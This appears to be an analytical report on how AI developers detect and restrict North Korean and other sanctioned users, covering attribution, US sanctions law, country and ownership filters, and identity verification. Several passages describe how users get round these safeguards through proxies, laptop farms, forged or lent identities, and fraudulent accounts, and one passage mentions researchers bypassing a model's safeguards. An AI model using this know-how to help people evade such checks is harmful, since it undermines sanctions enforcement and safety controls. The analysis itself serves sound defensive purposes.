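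Much of the evidence is indirect. Onyx Sleet's phishing documents contained details specific to each target, and hidden data in the files showed that the group had created dozens of them within minutes. A language model could do that, but so could an ordinary script that fills names into a template. Jade Sleet's pace might come from AI or from a larger staff. Microsoft has stronger evidence that a model helped write Coral Sleet's code, which used green ticks and red crosses as status markers and had chatty comments of a kind that models tend to write. These traits suggest only that some model was involved, and a careful programmer can delete them.

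Jasper Sleet's top ranking is the easiest to accept because OpenAI and Anthropic have both seen requests that IT workers appear to have typed.

### How sure the attributions are

For the developers the problem is reversed. They know that someone used their model and have to work out who it was.

| Case | How the developer found it | What links it to North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, job fraud, February 2025 | OpenAI does not say | The behaviour resembles what Microsoft and Google had described |
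| OpenAI, hacking, February 2025 | A tip from an industry partner | Methods that match Kimsuky's, and a "credible source" who linked an actor to APT38 |
| OpenAI, job fraud, June 2025 | OpenAI does not say | The behaviour resembles public accounts of the IT worker scheme |
| Anthropic, IT workers, August 2025 | Public reporting, then private exchanges of intelligence | Anthropic treats the link as established and gives no level of confidence |
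| OpenAI, Korean-language hacking, October 2025 | OpenAI does not say | Indicators that overlap with a report by the security company Trellix |

In both job fraud cases, OpenAI wrote that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. In the Korean-language case, it declined to make an attribution. The language and the hours of activity, which matched the time zones of China and the Korean peninsula, fit North Korea. But tens of millions of South Koreans speak the same language and live in one of those time zones. OpenAI added that it blocks access from North Korea. A North Korean who gets past such a block will appear to be somewhere else, which removes location evidence that might have helped with attribution.

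These cases are also less independent than they seem. OpenAI recognised job fraud by comparing it with what Microsoft and Google had published, and Anthropic started from public reporting. If those earlier descriptions leave out a kind of worker, such as one who is more careful or works in a different trade, the developers will tend to miss the same kind. The developers may also count some people who are not North Korean, because other fraudsters take remote jobs under false names and would ask a model for much the same help.

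Users' conversations with a model can make attribution firmer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose members hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but then told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their role was. Anthropic checked this against public sources and the official branding on their documents. No published North Korean case has evidence this strong. North Korean IT workers may be less inclined to reveal their employer because they work under false identities. They also have less need to, since a model can fix a web page without knowing who they work for.

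### How many users the developers miss

To use threat-disruption reports to judge how well detection works, an outsider would also need to know how many North Koreans use the service. No developer publishes an estimate of that number.

OpenAI comes closest to reporting how many North Korean IT workers it has caught. In February 2025 it said that its investigation of job fraud had led it to ban dozens of accounts, and that it could see only a small portion of the overall activity. MSMT's country figures for early 2025 add up to between 1,600 and 3,100 IT workers, and Schlomer spoke of thousands of operators. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, and if every account belonged to a different worker, OpenAI had caught at most about 6 percent of the workers, using the lowest count of 1,600. The share is smaller if some workers had several accounts or if some accounts belonged to facilitators. But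 nobody knows how many of the workers used ChatGPT. If only a few hundred did, OpenAI may have caught a sizable share of them.

Microsoft, by comparison, suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created, and by March 2026 it had disrupted thousands of accounts connected with the scheme. A worker with six personas needs six email addresses, because each employer expects a different one, but can write all six CVs from a single ChatGPT account. The gap between dozens and thousands therefore does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is worse at finding such accounts.

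Developers' choices about what to publish distort the picture further. Anthropic names no North Korean user among the hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors it does identify come from Russia, China, Iran and Yemen, among other places. North Koreans may still have been using Claude, since Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity, and by 2026 an IT worker asking for help with a web page was neither. Anthropic also withholds the countries in its five cases of biological research, so readers can't tell whether any of them involved North Korea.

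The same selection makes it hard to draw conclusions about weapons research. None of these companies has described a North Korean weapons institute using its models. But Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. A North Korean institute might be doing similar work unnoticed, using a model it runs itself, or working without one. The published cases give no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

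Anthropic came close to a count once, when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not name the states. A similar search for North Korean IT workers, with a published total and an estimate of how many it missed, would be more useful than another case study.

### Heavy use after two years of bans

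Developers have been banning North Korean accounts since at least October 2024, when Anthropic blocked sign-ups by the Contagious Interview malware campaign. Two years later, Microsoft found North Korean groups using AI more heavily than before, so bans by individual companies have not cut the state off from AI. Microsoft's findings provide little evidence about whether any one company's bans work, because Microsoft often infers the use of AI from what a group produces and does not name the model.

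Microsoft found signs of AI in Coral Sleet's OtterCookie malware, which Anthropic associates with Contagious Interview, a campaign it had turned away. The malware's developers evidently got help from some model. If that model was Claude, Anthropic's controls failed at a later attempt, but if it was another, they may have worked as intended. Microsoft names one product, the coding tool Cursor, as likely to have helped several groups, but Cursor offers models from more than one developer.

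The effect of an account ban depends on what the user does next. Returning to the same service under a new name takes perhaps an afternoon. Having to settle for a weaker model is a more lasting setback, even though the user keeps sending phishing emails. An IT worker may switch to a coding assistant provided by an employer, which a ban on personal accounts wouldn't affect. TraderTraitor had accounts for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which is equally consistent with the group moving from one to the other after a ban and with it wanting both.

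There is also no way to know how much these groups would have used AI if nobody had banned them. Programmers and office workers everywhere started using these tools over the same two years, as the models improved, so North Korean use could have risen steeply and still be lower, or more expensive, than it would have been without the bans.

Anthropic's claim that North Korean IT workers depended on Claude can be tested. If the workers it banned in 2025 could not function without Claude, and could not easily replace it, many of them should have started missing deadlines and losing their jobs soon afterwards. If they carried on as before, either they were more capable than Anthropic thought or they had found another model within days. Anthropic announced the bans too early to know what happened to the workers, and it did not return to the question in its cases from the following year. Employers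 who later discovered a North Korean on their staff could help answer it by checking whether that person's work suddenly got worse in the summer of 2025.

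## Country and ownership restrictions

American AI developers cannot lawfully serve North Korean IT workers, so blocking access from North Korea enforces a legal ban, while blocking access from China mostly enforces the developers' own choices.

### What US sanctions forbid

The main ban appears in *Prohibited exportation or reexportation of goods, services, or technology to North Korea*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers "any goods, services, or technology" that go to North Korea, directly or indirectly, from the United States or from a US person anywhere. Answering a user's questions is a service, and the ban makes no exception for free services, so it covers free chatbot accounts as well as paid ones.

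The ban also applies to North Koreans working abroad for their government. Under the same regulations, the Treasury presumes that a service performed for the North Korean government benefits North Korea, wherever the provider performs it. The regulations define the government to include anyone who acts for it, directly or indirectly. So if an IT worker in Shenyang is on a team that belongs to a state body, an AI developer that helps the worker fix a web page has probably exported a service to North Korea.

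Other providers of online services have read the ban just as broadly. East Carolina University's *Guidance for Academic and Research Activities* (2018) says staff may not offer any online course to people who ordinarily live in North Korea, wherever they currently are. A developer also cannot pass such a customer to a foreign affiliate, because the regulations forbid Americans to refer or facilitate business they could not do themselves.

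The Treasury enforces these restrictions under strict liability, so it can fine a company without proving that the company knew whom it was serving. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In criminal cases, however, prosecutors must prove that the company broke the law wilfully.

Strict liability, taken literally, makes a developer responsible for every North Korean who deceives it with a borrowed American identity. In practice, the Treasury considers how careful the company was and whether it reported the violation itself, so a diligent developer is unlikely to face a large penalty over one well-disguised user. A developer takes a greater risk if it ignores evidence it already has. BitPay, an American payment company, checked its merchant customers but not the people who paid them, although it held location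 data on those people. It handled 2,102 payments from people in sanctioned places, including North Korea, and paid $507,375 in 2021 to settle the case. An AI developer also receives a network address with every request and would struggle to justify not checking it.

### Who counts as a sanctioned company

The Treasury publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. Under its 50 percent rule, the same restrictions apply to any company in which listed people together own half or more, even if the company is not on the list. If one listed person owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, Americans may not deal with it. The rule also covers indirect ownership. If a listed person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of a second, the restrictions apply to both.

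The North Korean rules go further than this ownership calculation because they count any company the North Korean government controls as part of that government, regardless of how many shares it holds. A front company with no North Korean shareholders may therefore fall under the ban.

This makes the law broad but hard to apply. A developer can check a customer's name against the Treasury's list in a fraction of a second. Adding up shareholdings takes longer and depends on company records, which some countries don't publish. Control without ownership may leave no public record, and it is how a facilitator would normally run a company for a North Korean team.

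### The exemptions, and the contrast with Iran

US sanctions law has long protected the exchange of information, and the North Korean regulations exempt "information or informational materials" in any format. An American can send a North Korean a published book, for example. But the exemption covers only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and it excludes business consulting. A chatbot writes each answer after the user asks for it, so its developer would struggle to argue that the exemption applies.

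The other exceptions are narrow. The regulations exempt personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and a general licence (a standing permission that requires no application) covers telecommunications and mail. United Nations employees may receive services for their official business, so a developer could lawfully serve one in Pyongyang. Another licence, in eCFR's *Transactions ordinarily incident to the exportation or reexportation to North Korea*, spares exporters a second permission for the transactions that accompany an export, but only if the Commerce Department has already approved that export.

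In 2022, during protests in Iran, the Treasury issued General License D-2, which lets American companies offer Iranians many services connected with communicating over the internet. Nothing comparable exists for North Korea. The licence lists social media, video calls, online learning and automated translation, and it extends to cloud services that support them. It predates ChatGPT and does not mention chatbots. A developer that wanted to reach ordinary Iranians could argue that the licence covers some uses of a model, though not with much confidence, and Anthropic blocks Iran anyway.

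### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable

Sanctions restrict dealings with particular countries, governments and people. In June 2026 the US government issued a much broader order that barred every foreigner from two AI models.

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of approved partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for every customer.

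The government has not published the directive, but the law firm Mayer Brown explains its legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation that lets it require a licence where goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence services.

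Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters are common, but that Commerce normally uses them to stop sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese companies that want advanced chips. This letter covered every foreigner in the world. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that customers' remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on Commerce's website. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

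The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government's reaction was excessive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

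On June 26 Commerce let a limited number of trusted users back onto Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a sign of "de-escalation" in a four-month dispute between the company and the administration. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and users began to regain access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The lawsuit was still pending when the controls ended, so the government had not had to defend its claim that remote use is an export.

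The order changed little for North Koreans, whom sanctions already barred. But it showed that Anthropic, a leading developer, could not separate its users by nationality at short notice. The company wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could see where a connection seemed to come from, but it could not tell a foreigner in Texas from an American there.

### Proposals for cloud companies and remote access

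In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models. The identification requirement goes back to an executive order that President Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. The reporting requirement also relied on an order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce appears never to have finished the rule, so cloud companies are not bound by either requirement.

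Even if the rule had been finished, it would have missed most of the relevant users. It applied to renting out computing power on which customers run software they choose, so it would not obviously have covered a developer that sells access to a ready-made model. Its detailed checks were also only for foreigners, so a North Korean using a stolen American identity would have faced them only if the provider had first realized that the customer was not American.

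The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over foreigners who use controlled technology over the internet. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips that they are barred from buying. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and the law firm Mayer Brown still listed it as pending on June 30. The firm sees the bill as a sign that Congress does not think Commerce already has this power, which would weaken the legal theory behind the Fable order.

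Neither proposal would do much about North Korea. The Treasury can already punish a developer for serving a North Korean over the internet, but developers lack a way to recognise North Korean users.

### How developers apply the restrictions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the countries where customers may use their APIs. All three leave out North Korea, Iran, Russia and mainland China. Only North Korea and Iran are under comprehensive sanctions, so the lists go well beyond what sanctions law requires.

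A list of supported countries restricts access only if the company enforces it. OpenAI's list omitted China from the start, but many Chinese programmers used its API until July 2024, when the company began to block traffic from unsupported regions more thoroughly. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, continued to serve eligible business customers in China, so a Chinese company could lose access to a model through OpenAI and keep it through Microsoft. Google also has separate arrangements for its consumer app, its API and its cloud customers, so users can't tell from a model's name alone which countries' residents may use it.

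To apply the list, a developer looks up the country of a user's IP address. It may also require a phone number from a supported country and refuse payment cards from elsewhere. When these details indicate different countries, some developers ask for an identity document.

In September 2025, Anthropic added a rule against serving companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, even through a subsidiary abroad. Neither OpenAI nor Google had a comparable public rule at the time.

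Anthropic's test calculates ownership as the Treasury does, but it is based on where a company's owners have their headquarters rather than whether they are on a sanctions list. A Singapore company that is 60 percent owned by an ordinary Chinese retailer would pass the Treasury's test and fail Anthropic's. A company owned by a Vietnamese facilitator who secretly works for North Korea would pass both until the Treasury listed the facilitator or somebody discovered the connection.

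Each filter checks something linked to the user rather than the user's identity. The table shows how this applies to an IT worker in China who has a facilitator's help.

| Filter | What it identifies | What the developer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | The computer that connects to the service | The facilitator's home or office |
| Phone country | The country that issued the number | The facilitator's country |
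| Payment country | The bank that issued the card | The facilitator's bank |
| Ownership test | The owners that a customer declares or a register shows | A genuine employer, or a front company with a local owner |

### What gets through

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse provides the best public evidence of how these filters fail. The three Iranian propaganda operations that revealed themselves in conversation had first got past checks on network location and the country of the phone number, because their members had prepared for both.

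A virologist in an unsupported region appeared to be in the United States, and Anthropic's country block did not stop them from exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biological safety filters did limit the damage, because they block high-risk biology on the stronger models, and the researcher ended up using two of the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.

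A group of freelance programmers in Russia got further. They opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, again by disguising their location, and in mid-May 2026 began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The group had therefore evaded the country block for months before it gave Anthropic any reason to investigate it for weapons work. Like the Ryugyong team, whose IT workers held foreign jobs while colleagues sought drone parts, it mixed routine contracts with military projects.

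Ownership restrictions fail in similar ways. A user in China who wrote specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic also says that people affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese company that the ownership test excludes, ran the largest known campaign to copy Claude's abilities. They used thousands of fraudulent accounts, many of which came through proxy services, so Anthropic could not stop them by refusing Alibaba as a customer.

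Anthropic chose which cases to describe. Its 30-day search for activity by adversarial state institutions is closer to a measurement, and it found roughly 35 research efforts. Some of the work had possible military or other harmful uses, and Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its controls.

"Routinely" seems fair for 35 efforts found in a single month's search. But the filters' failure rate is unknown, because Anthropic did not publish how many similar users they had turned away. The rate would be 50 percent if the filters had stopped 35 other efforts, and about 1 percent if they had stopped 3,500. Anthropic might also have missed teams that hid their institution as well as their location.

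The search also shows that a country restriction poorly distinguishes dangerous research from ordinary research. Most of the scientists who got around it were doing work that Anthropic considered ordinary. To see why the cases that worried it most were dangerous, the company had to look at the research and the institution, which were much more informative than the country.

### Why location says least about North Koreans

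The Iranian propagandists and the virologist had to disguise their locations to use Claude. A North Korean IT worker has already done this to hold a job, so a country block adds almost no extra work.

Extending the block to the countries where the workers live does little to keep them out. China has about 1.1 billion internet users, and by MSMT's count roughly one in a million of them is a North Korean IT worker. A developer that blocks all connections from China excludes everyone else there too, and still misses any worker whose connection appears to come from somewhere else, such as Arizona.

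The filter reveals almost as little about users inside North Korea. The country has only about a thousand internet addresses of its own, and a developer can block them all with a single rule. But the IT workers there also need foreign employers to think they are somewhere else, so they have little reason to contact an AI developer from one of those addresses. A developer that sees no visits from North Korean addresses therefore can't tell whether no North Koreans use its service or hundreds do.

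Sanctions apply to an IT worker in Shenyang because the worker works for North Korea, but a country filter checks where the connection comes from. A developer can therefore break sanctions law even if its country block works perfectly.

### The case for keeping the filters

Country blocks are still worth keeping for North Korea, mainly because very few people with a lawful reason to use a commercial model would connect from a North Korean address. A developer that left those addresses open would gain almost no customers and would have a poor defence if the Treasury investigated.

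Blocks presumably also stop casual users, who would try a service if it were open but won't obtain a foreign phone number to use it. No developer publishes how many people give up at this point, so the size of the effect is a guess. It is probably large in China, Russia and Iran, but North Korea has hardly any casual users.

A country restriction may be more useful as a rule than as a filter, because it gives a developer grounds to ban an account when the content alone does not. In two of Anthropic's biological cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The safety filters let most of the work through by design, since the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region, which did not require proving that either meant harm.

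The same reasoning applies to a North Korean who uses a model only to fix web pages. The requests break no rule against malicious code or weapons, but sanctions law requires the model's developer to close the account once it works out who the user works for.

The main argument against country blocks is that they push determined users towards proxy services, which hide far more from the developer than a direct connection would. This is a serious objection for China, where developers mostly impose the block by choice and have to weigh the casual users they turn away against the determined ones they can no longer monitor. American developers have no such choice about North Korea, and its IT workers would have to hide who they are from their employers whether or not an AI company blocked them.

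## Identity verification

A country block checks a user's network address, which North Korean IT workers already know how to disguise. Identity verification, the most demanding part of a KYC check, requires a government document and usually a live picture of the user's face. To pass, a worker needs a good forgery or someone else's papers, and may need a helper to appear on camera.

North Korean teams have obtained all of these for freelance sites and banks, so an identity check is unlikely to keep them out altogether. It can still make each account more expensive and give investigators a name and a face. A developer has to weigh these benefits against the burden on honest users, who vastly outnumber the North Koreans.

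### How a check works

Developers usually hire a specialist company to run the check. Anthropic uses Persona Identities, which collects the images and stores them on its own systems, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

The user starts by photographing a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, presumably because a copy loses detail that would help expose a forgery. This step shows only that the user has something that looks like an ID.

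Software then tests whether the document is genuine by looking for altered photographs, wrong typefaces and inconsistent numbers. The machine-readable lines in a passport include digits calculated from the passport number and the holder's date of birth, which a careless forger gets wrong. Most modern passports also contain a chip with a copy of the photograph and the issuing government's digital signature. Many phones can read the chip, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions ask only for pictures. If the document passes, the company has some reason to think that a government issued it, though not necessarily to the person who submitted it.

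The user then takes a selfie. Liveness detection software is meant to distinguish a living person from a photograph, a mask or a replayed video. In an active test, the user has to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test analyses the picture without giving instructions. Passing either test suggests that a real person was in front of the camera, but doesn't show who it was.

The face match connects that person to the document. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar the two templates are. The company chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. If it raises that minimum, the software admits fewer impostors who resemble the document's owner but rejects more honest people whose passport photos are ten years old. A match is good evidence that the document's owner took part in the check.

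The company can then compare the name and date of birth with sanctions lists. Searching by name alone produces many false matches, particularly for Koreans, because about one in five has the surname Kim. Finding no match means only that no government has listed the person yet.

Finally, the company approves the user, refuses them or asks for more evidence. If the user appeals, a human reviewer can correct a software error. Anthropic's staff can look at the images on Persona's platform when they review an appeal.

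A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* estimates that verification usually takes less than five minutes, but the account may last for years. Even a perfect check would establish only who sat in front of the camera that day, and somebody else could be using the account the next day.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API to verify their identity in return for access to its advanced models. Someone at the organisation had to provide an ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

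The limit on reuse seems to have become stricter since then. In October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* said that a person may verify only one account or organisation, and that further attempts could lead to blocked access. It did not mention 90 days. OpenAI may also ask a business for its registration number, tax identifier and official documents, check them against government records and screen the business for compliance risks.

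A limit like this matters most to someone who manages identities in bulk. Oleksandr Didenko, the Ukrainian who supplied identities to North Korean workers, had as many as 871. Under a 90-day limit, each identity could verify about four organisations a year, or nearly 3,500 a year altogether. Under the newer rule, each could verify only one, for a total of 871, and a successor to Didenko would then have to find new people.

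OpenAI also "occasionally" asks individual users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* In June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live video selfie. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* took this as a sign that checks were spreading to ordinary users. But OpenAI also uses identity checks to let adults prove their age when its software mistakes them for minors, and it is impossible to tell from a screenshot which kind of check this was.

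Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, Michael Aciman, described them in June as an alternative to suspension for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. By September, Anthropic had named two of the triggers, which were signs that someone is reselling Claude without permission and signs that an account is operating from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the checks. It may also ask for ID before a user can reach certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. A user who verifies an organisation must supply its name, address and registration number as well as their own ID.

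A customer who fails OpenAI's organisation check keeps whatever access they already had. An IT worker can therefore ignore the check, since a middling model is enough for much of the job. A customer who fails or ignores Anthropic's check can lose the whole account, but a careful IT worker is less likely to face it. A worker who connects through a laptop farm in Arizona and resells nothing gives neither of the signals that Anthropic names, so the company would need some other reason to ask for verification, such as what the worker types.

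A worker employed by a genuine American company may avoid the identity check by using the company's business subscription. Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect in July 2026, covers Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026).

### Forged documents and lent identities

A worker who puts their own photograph on a forged document, as the team in Dandong did, will pass the live selfie and the face match, so only the document inspection can catch them. The face match should stop a worker using a stolen document, but none of the checks will stop a person who lends their identity for money.

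The trade in Claude accounts suggests that sellers find it harder to forge an identity than to use a real person's. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that people in Chinese-language forums discuss services that produce fake documents with AI, but criticise their quality and warn that the operators may be collecting customers' photographs. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians. One widely shared post on the Chinese social network RedNote described a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle journey from Bali to Sumatra to offer villagers cash for taking part in identity checks.

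Nobody has independently confirmed the deals in that post, and an advertisement doesn't prove the account works. The sellers do not guarantee that Anthropic won't ban the account later. Still, if forged documents passed easily, there would be little reason to pay villagers. Anthropic's checks have probably made these accounts more expensive, though they have not closed the market.

It is also unclear how often people lend their identities outside AI. The cases in Argentina and Japan come from investigations of people already under suspicion, so they do not show what share of all verified accounts are used by someone other than the person who was verified. Criminals have also captured real people's verification sessions, so the owner of an identity may not know that anyone has used it.

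A developer can make lending harder by asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times. A broker then has to keep each lender available, which is why some Ukrainian brokers already pay lenders every month. Anthropic seems to repeat some checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a user who said they passed on October 31, 2026, then faced a second review on November 12 and lost the account. In September, Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after the user has passed. Antipov notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic uses it, or how well the company detects people who verify accounts for others.

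Even a strict limit on reusing an identity works only within one company. A villager who has lent an identity to verify an OpenAI account can probably do the same for a Claude account the next day. Anthropic promises to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners and with authorities that make a valid legal demand. This protects honest users but makes it harder for developers to notice the same lender at several services.

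Some people can also get new identities easily. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic does not say whether those subscriptions had gone through a document check, so the case does not show that such a check failed.

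### How often the checks fail

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security ran a large independent test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, at a laboratory in Maryland. The laboratory tested seven document inspection systems on a mixture of fraudulent documents and genuine ones from Maryland and California. Only one system met the target for rejecting forgeries, only one other met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none met both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

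This is a problem for AI developers because document inspection is the only step that can catch a worker who puts their own face on a forged ID. Developers also accept documents from many countries, and software that performs poorly on IDs from two American states will probably do no better on Indonesian or Argentine ones.

Face matching works better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the programme tested 16 vendors with 1,632 volunteers and that most of the systems matched faces adequately. But honest users can fail for trivial reasons. In an earlier round, many systems had trouble even reading the face on the document, often because the picture was rotated, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

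Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the liveness results varied widely across six active and 12 passive systems. The best active system missed none of the laboratory's attacks, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports its developer's success. That result is impressive, but it covers only the attacks that the laboratory tried.

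The best liveness software also did well in an older test. Ngan, Grother and Hom, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, evaluated passive systems for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, in 2023. The best of the 82 algorithms caught most attempts to fool them, and combining several algorithms improved detection, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. Criminals' image generators have improved a great deal since then, so these results may overstate how well software that hasn't been updated works now.

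In the first half of 2026, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent at companies in various industries, Antipov reports. In 86.2 percent of cases somebody had held up a fake image or used some other imitation, and 76.5 percent of attempts involved no AI-generated picture. But Persona can count only the attempts it caught, so the low share of AI images could mean that few criminals use them or that the best ones get through.

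None of these figures measures identity lending. In a laboratory test, accepting a genuine person who presents their own genuine document is correct, so accepting a villager whom a broker has paid would also count as correct.

Allowing more attempts also gives a user with forged documents a better chance of passing. Suppose software catches 90 percent of forgeries and a user may submit three different ones. If each result is independent of the others, the software would catch all three only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter of users who submitted three forgeries would get in. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that most failures are due to problems a better photograph or another ID would solve.

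OpenAI can be much less forgiving. A customer on its community forum, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID, and OpenAI then told the customer verification was no longer available to the organisation. A sensible compromise would let users retake a blurred photograph freely but treat a second, different identity as a warning sign.

### Why a flag leads to a check and not a ban

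A hypothetical developer has 1 billion users, 10,000 of whom work for sanctioned states. Its software flags 90 percent of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. That gives 9,000 correct flags and about 1 million wrong ones, so only about 0.9 percent of the flagged users work for a sanctioned state.

The software in this example wrongly flags only one honest user in a thousand, but there are 100,000 honest users for every state-linked one. The real ratio could be worse. MSMT's figures imply at most about 3,100 North Korean IT workers in early 2025. If they were the only targets and each had one account, about 0.3 percent of the flags would be correct.

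If the developer banned everyone it flagged, it would remove a million honest users along with 9,000 state-linked ones. It could instead ask flagged users for an ID. Suppose that 2 percent of honest users fail the check or give up, and that half of the state-linked users pass with a borrowed identity or a good forgery. The table compares banning flagged users, checking flagged users, and checking everyone.

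| Policy in the hypothetical | State-linked users who lose access | Honest users who lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged user | 9,000 | About 1 million |
| Check flagged users and ban those who fail | 4,500 | About 20,000 |
| Check every user and ban those who fail | 5,000 | About 20 million |

Checking the identity of flagged users catches half as many state-linked users as banning everyone flagged, but it preserves access for 98 percent of the honest users a ban would shut out. Checking every user catches only 500 more state-linked users and shuts out nearly 20 million more honest ones. On these numbers, checking only flagged users looks clearly best, though it still makes a million honest people hand over their documents.

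The check also leaves 4,500 state-linked users with verified accounts. If the developer then trusts those accounts more than others, the check does some harm. Passing it should therefore lower suspicion only a little when the original flag was strong, and the developer should keep watching the account.

Anthropic's enforcement figures show that some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese account of Claude bans, reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 (袁, 2026).

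The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about 3 percent in 2025 to more than 10 percent in early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. The figures cover bans for every reason, and many of the 11.4 million accounts presumably belonged to automated networks whose operators do not appeal. Successful appeals are only a minimum count of mistaken bans, since some honest users will not have appealed either.

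Software can also produce a defensible result for the wrong reason. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who had used Claude for more than a year when Anthropic closed the account because its systems classified the user as under 18. The user was an adult, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China at any age. An identity check that verified only age would have reinstated an account that the company's rules forbid.

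Strict enforcement also costs the developer money. According to 袁, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later judged to have broken its rules. On revenue of roughly $33 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Most of those customers were surely not working for sanctioned states, but earning this much from rule-breakers gives a company a financial reason not to look for them too hard.

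### Privacy and exclusion

Users can't change their faces after a data leak as they could a password. Techzine points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to request biometric data but does not specify exactly when it will do so. SC Media reports that users have also criticised Persona for how long it keeps data and for its ties to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic.

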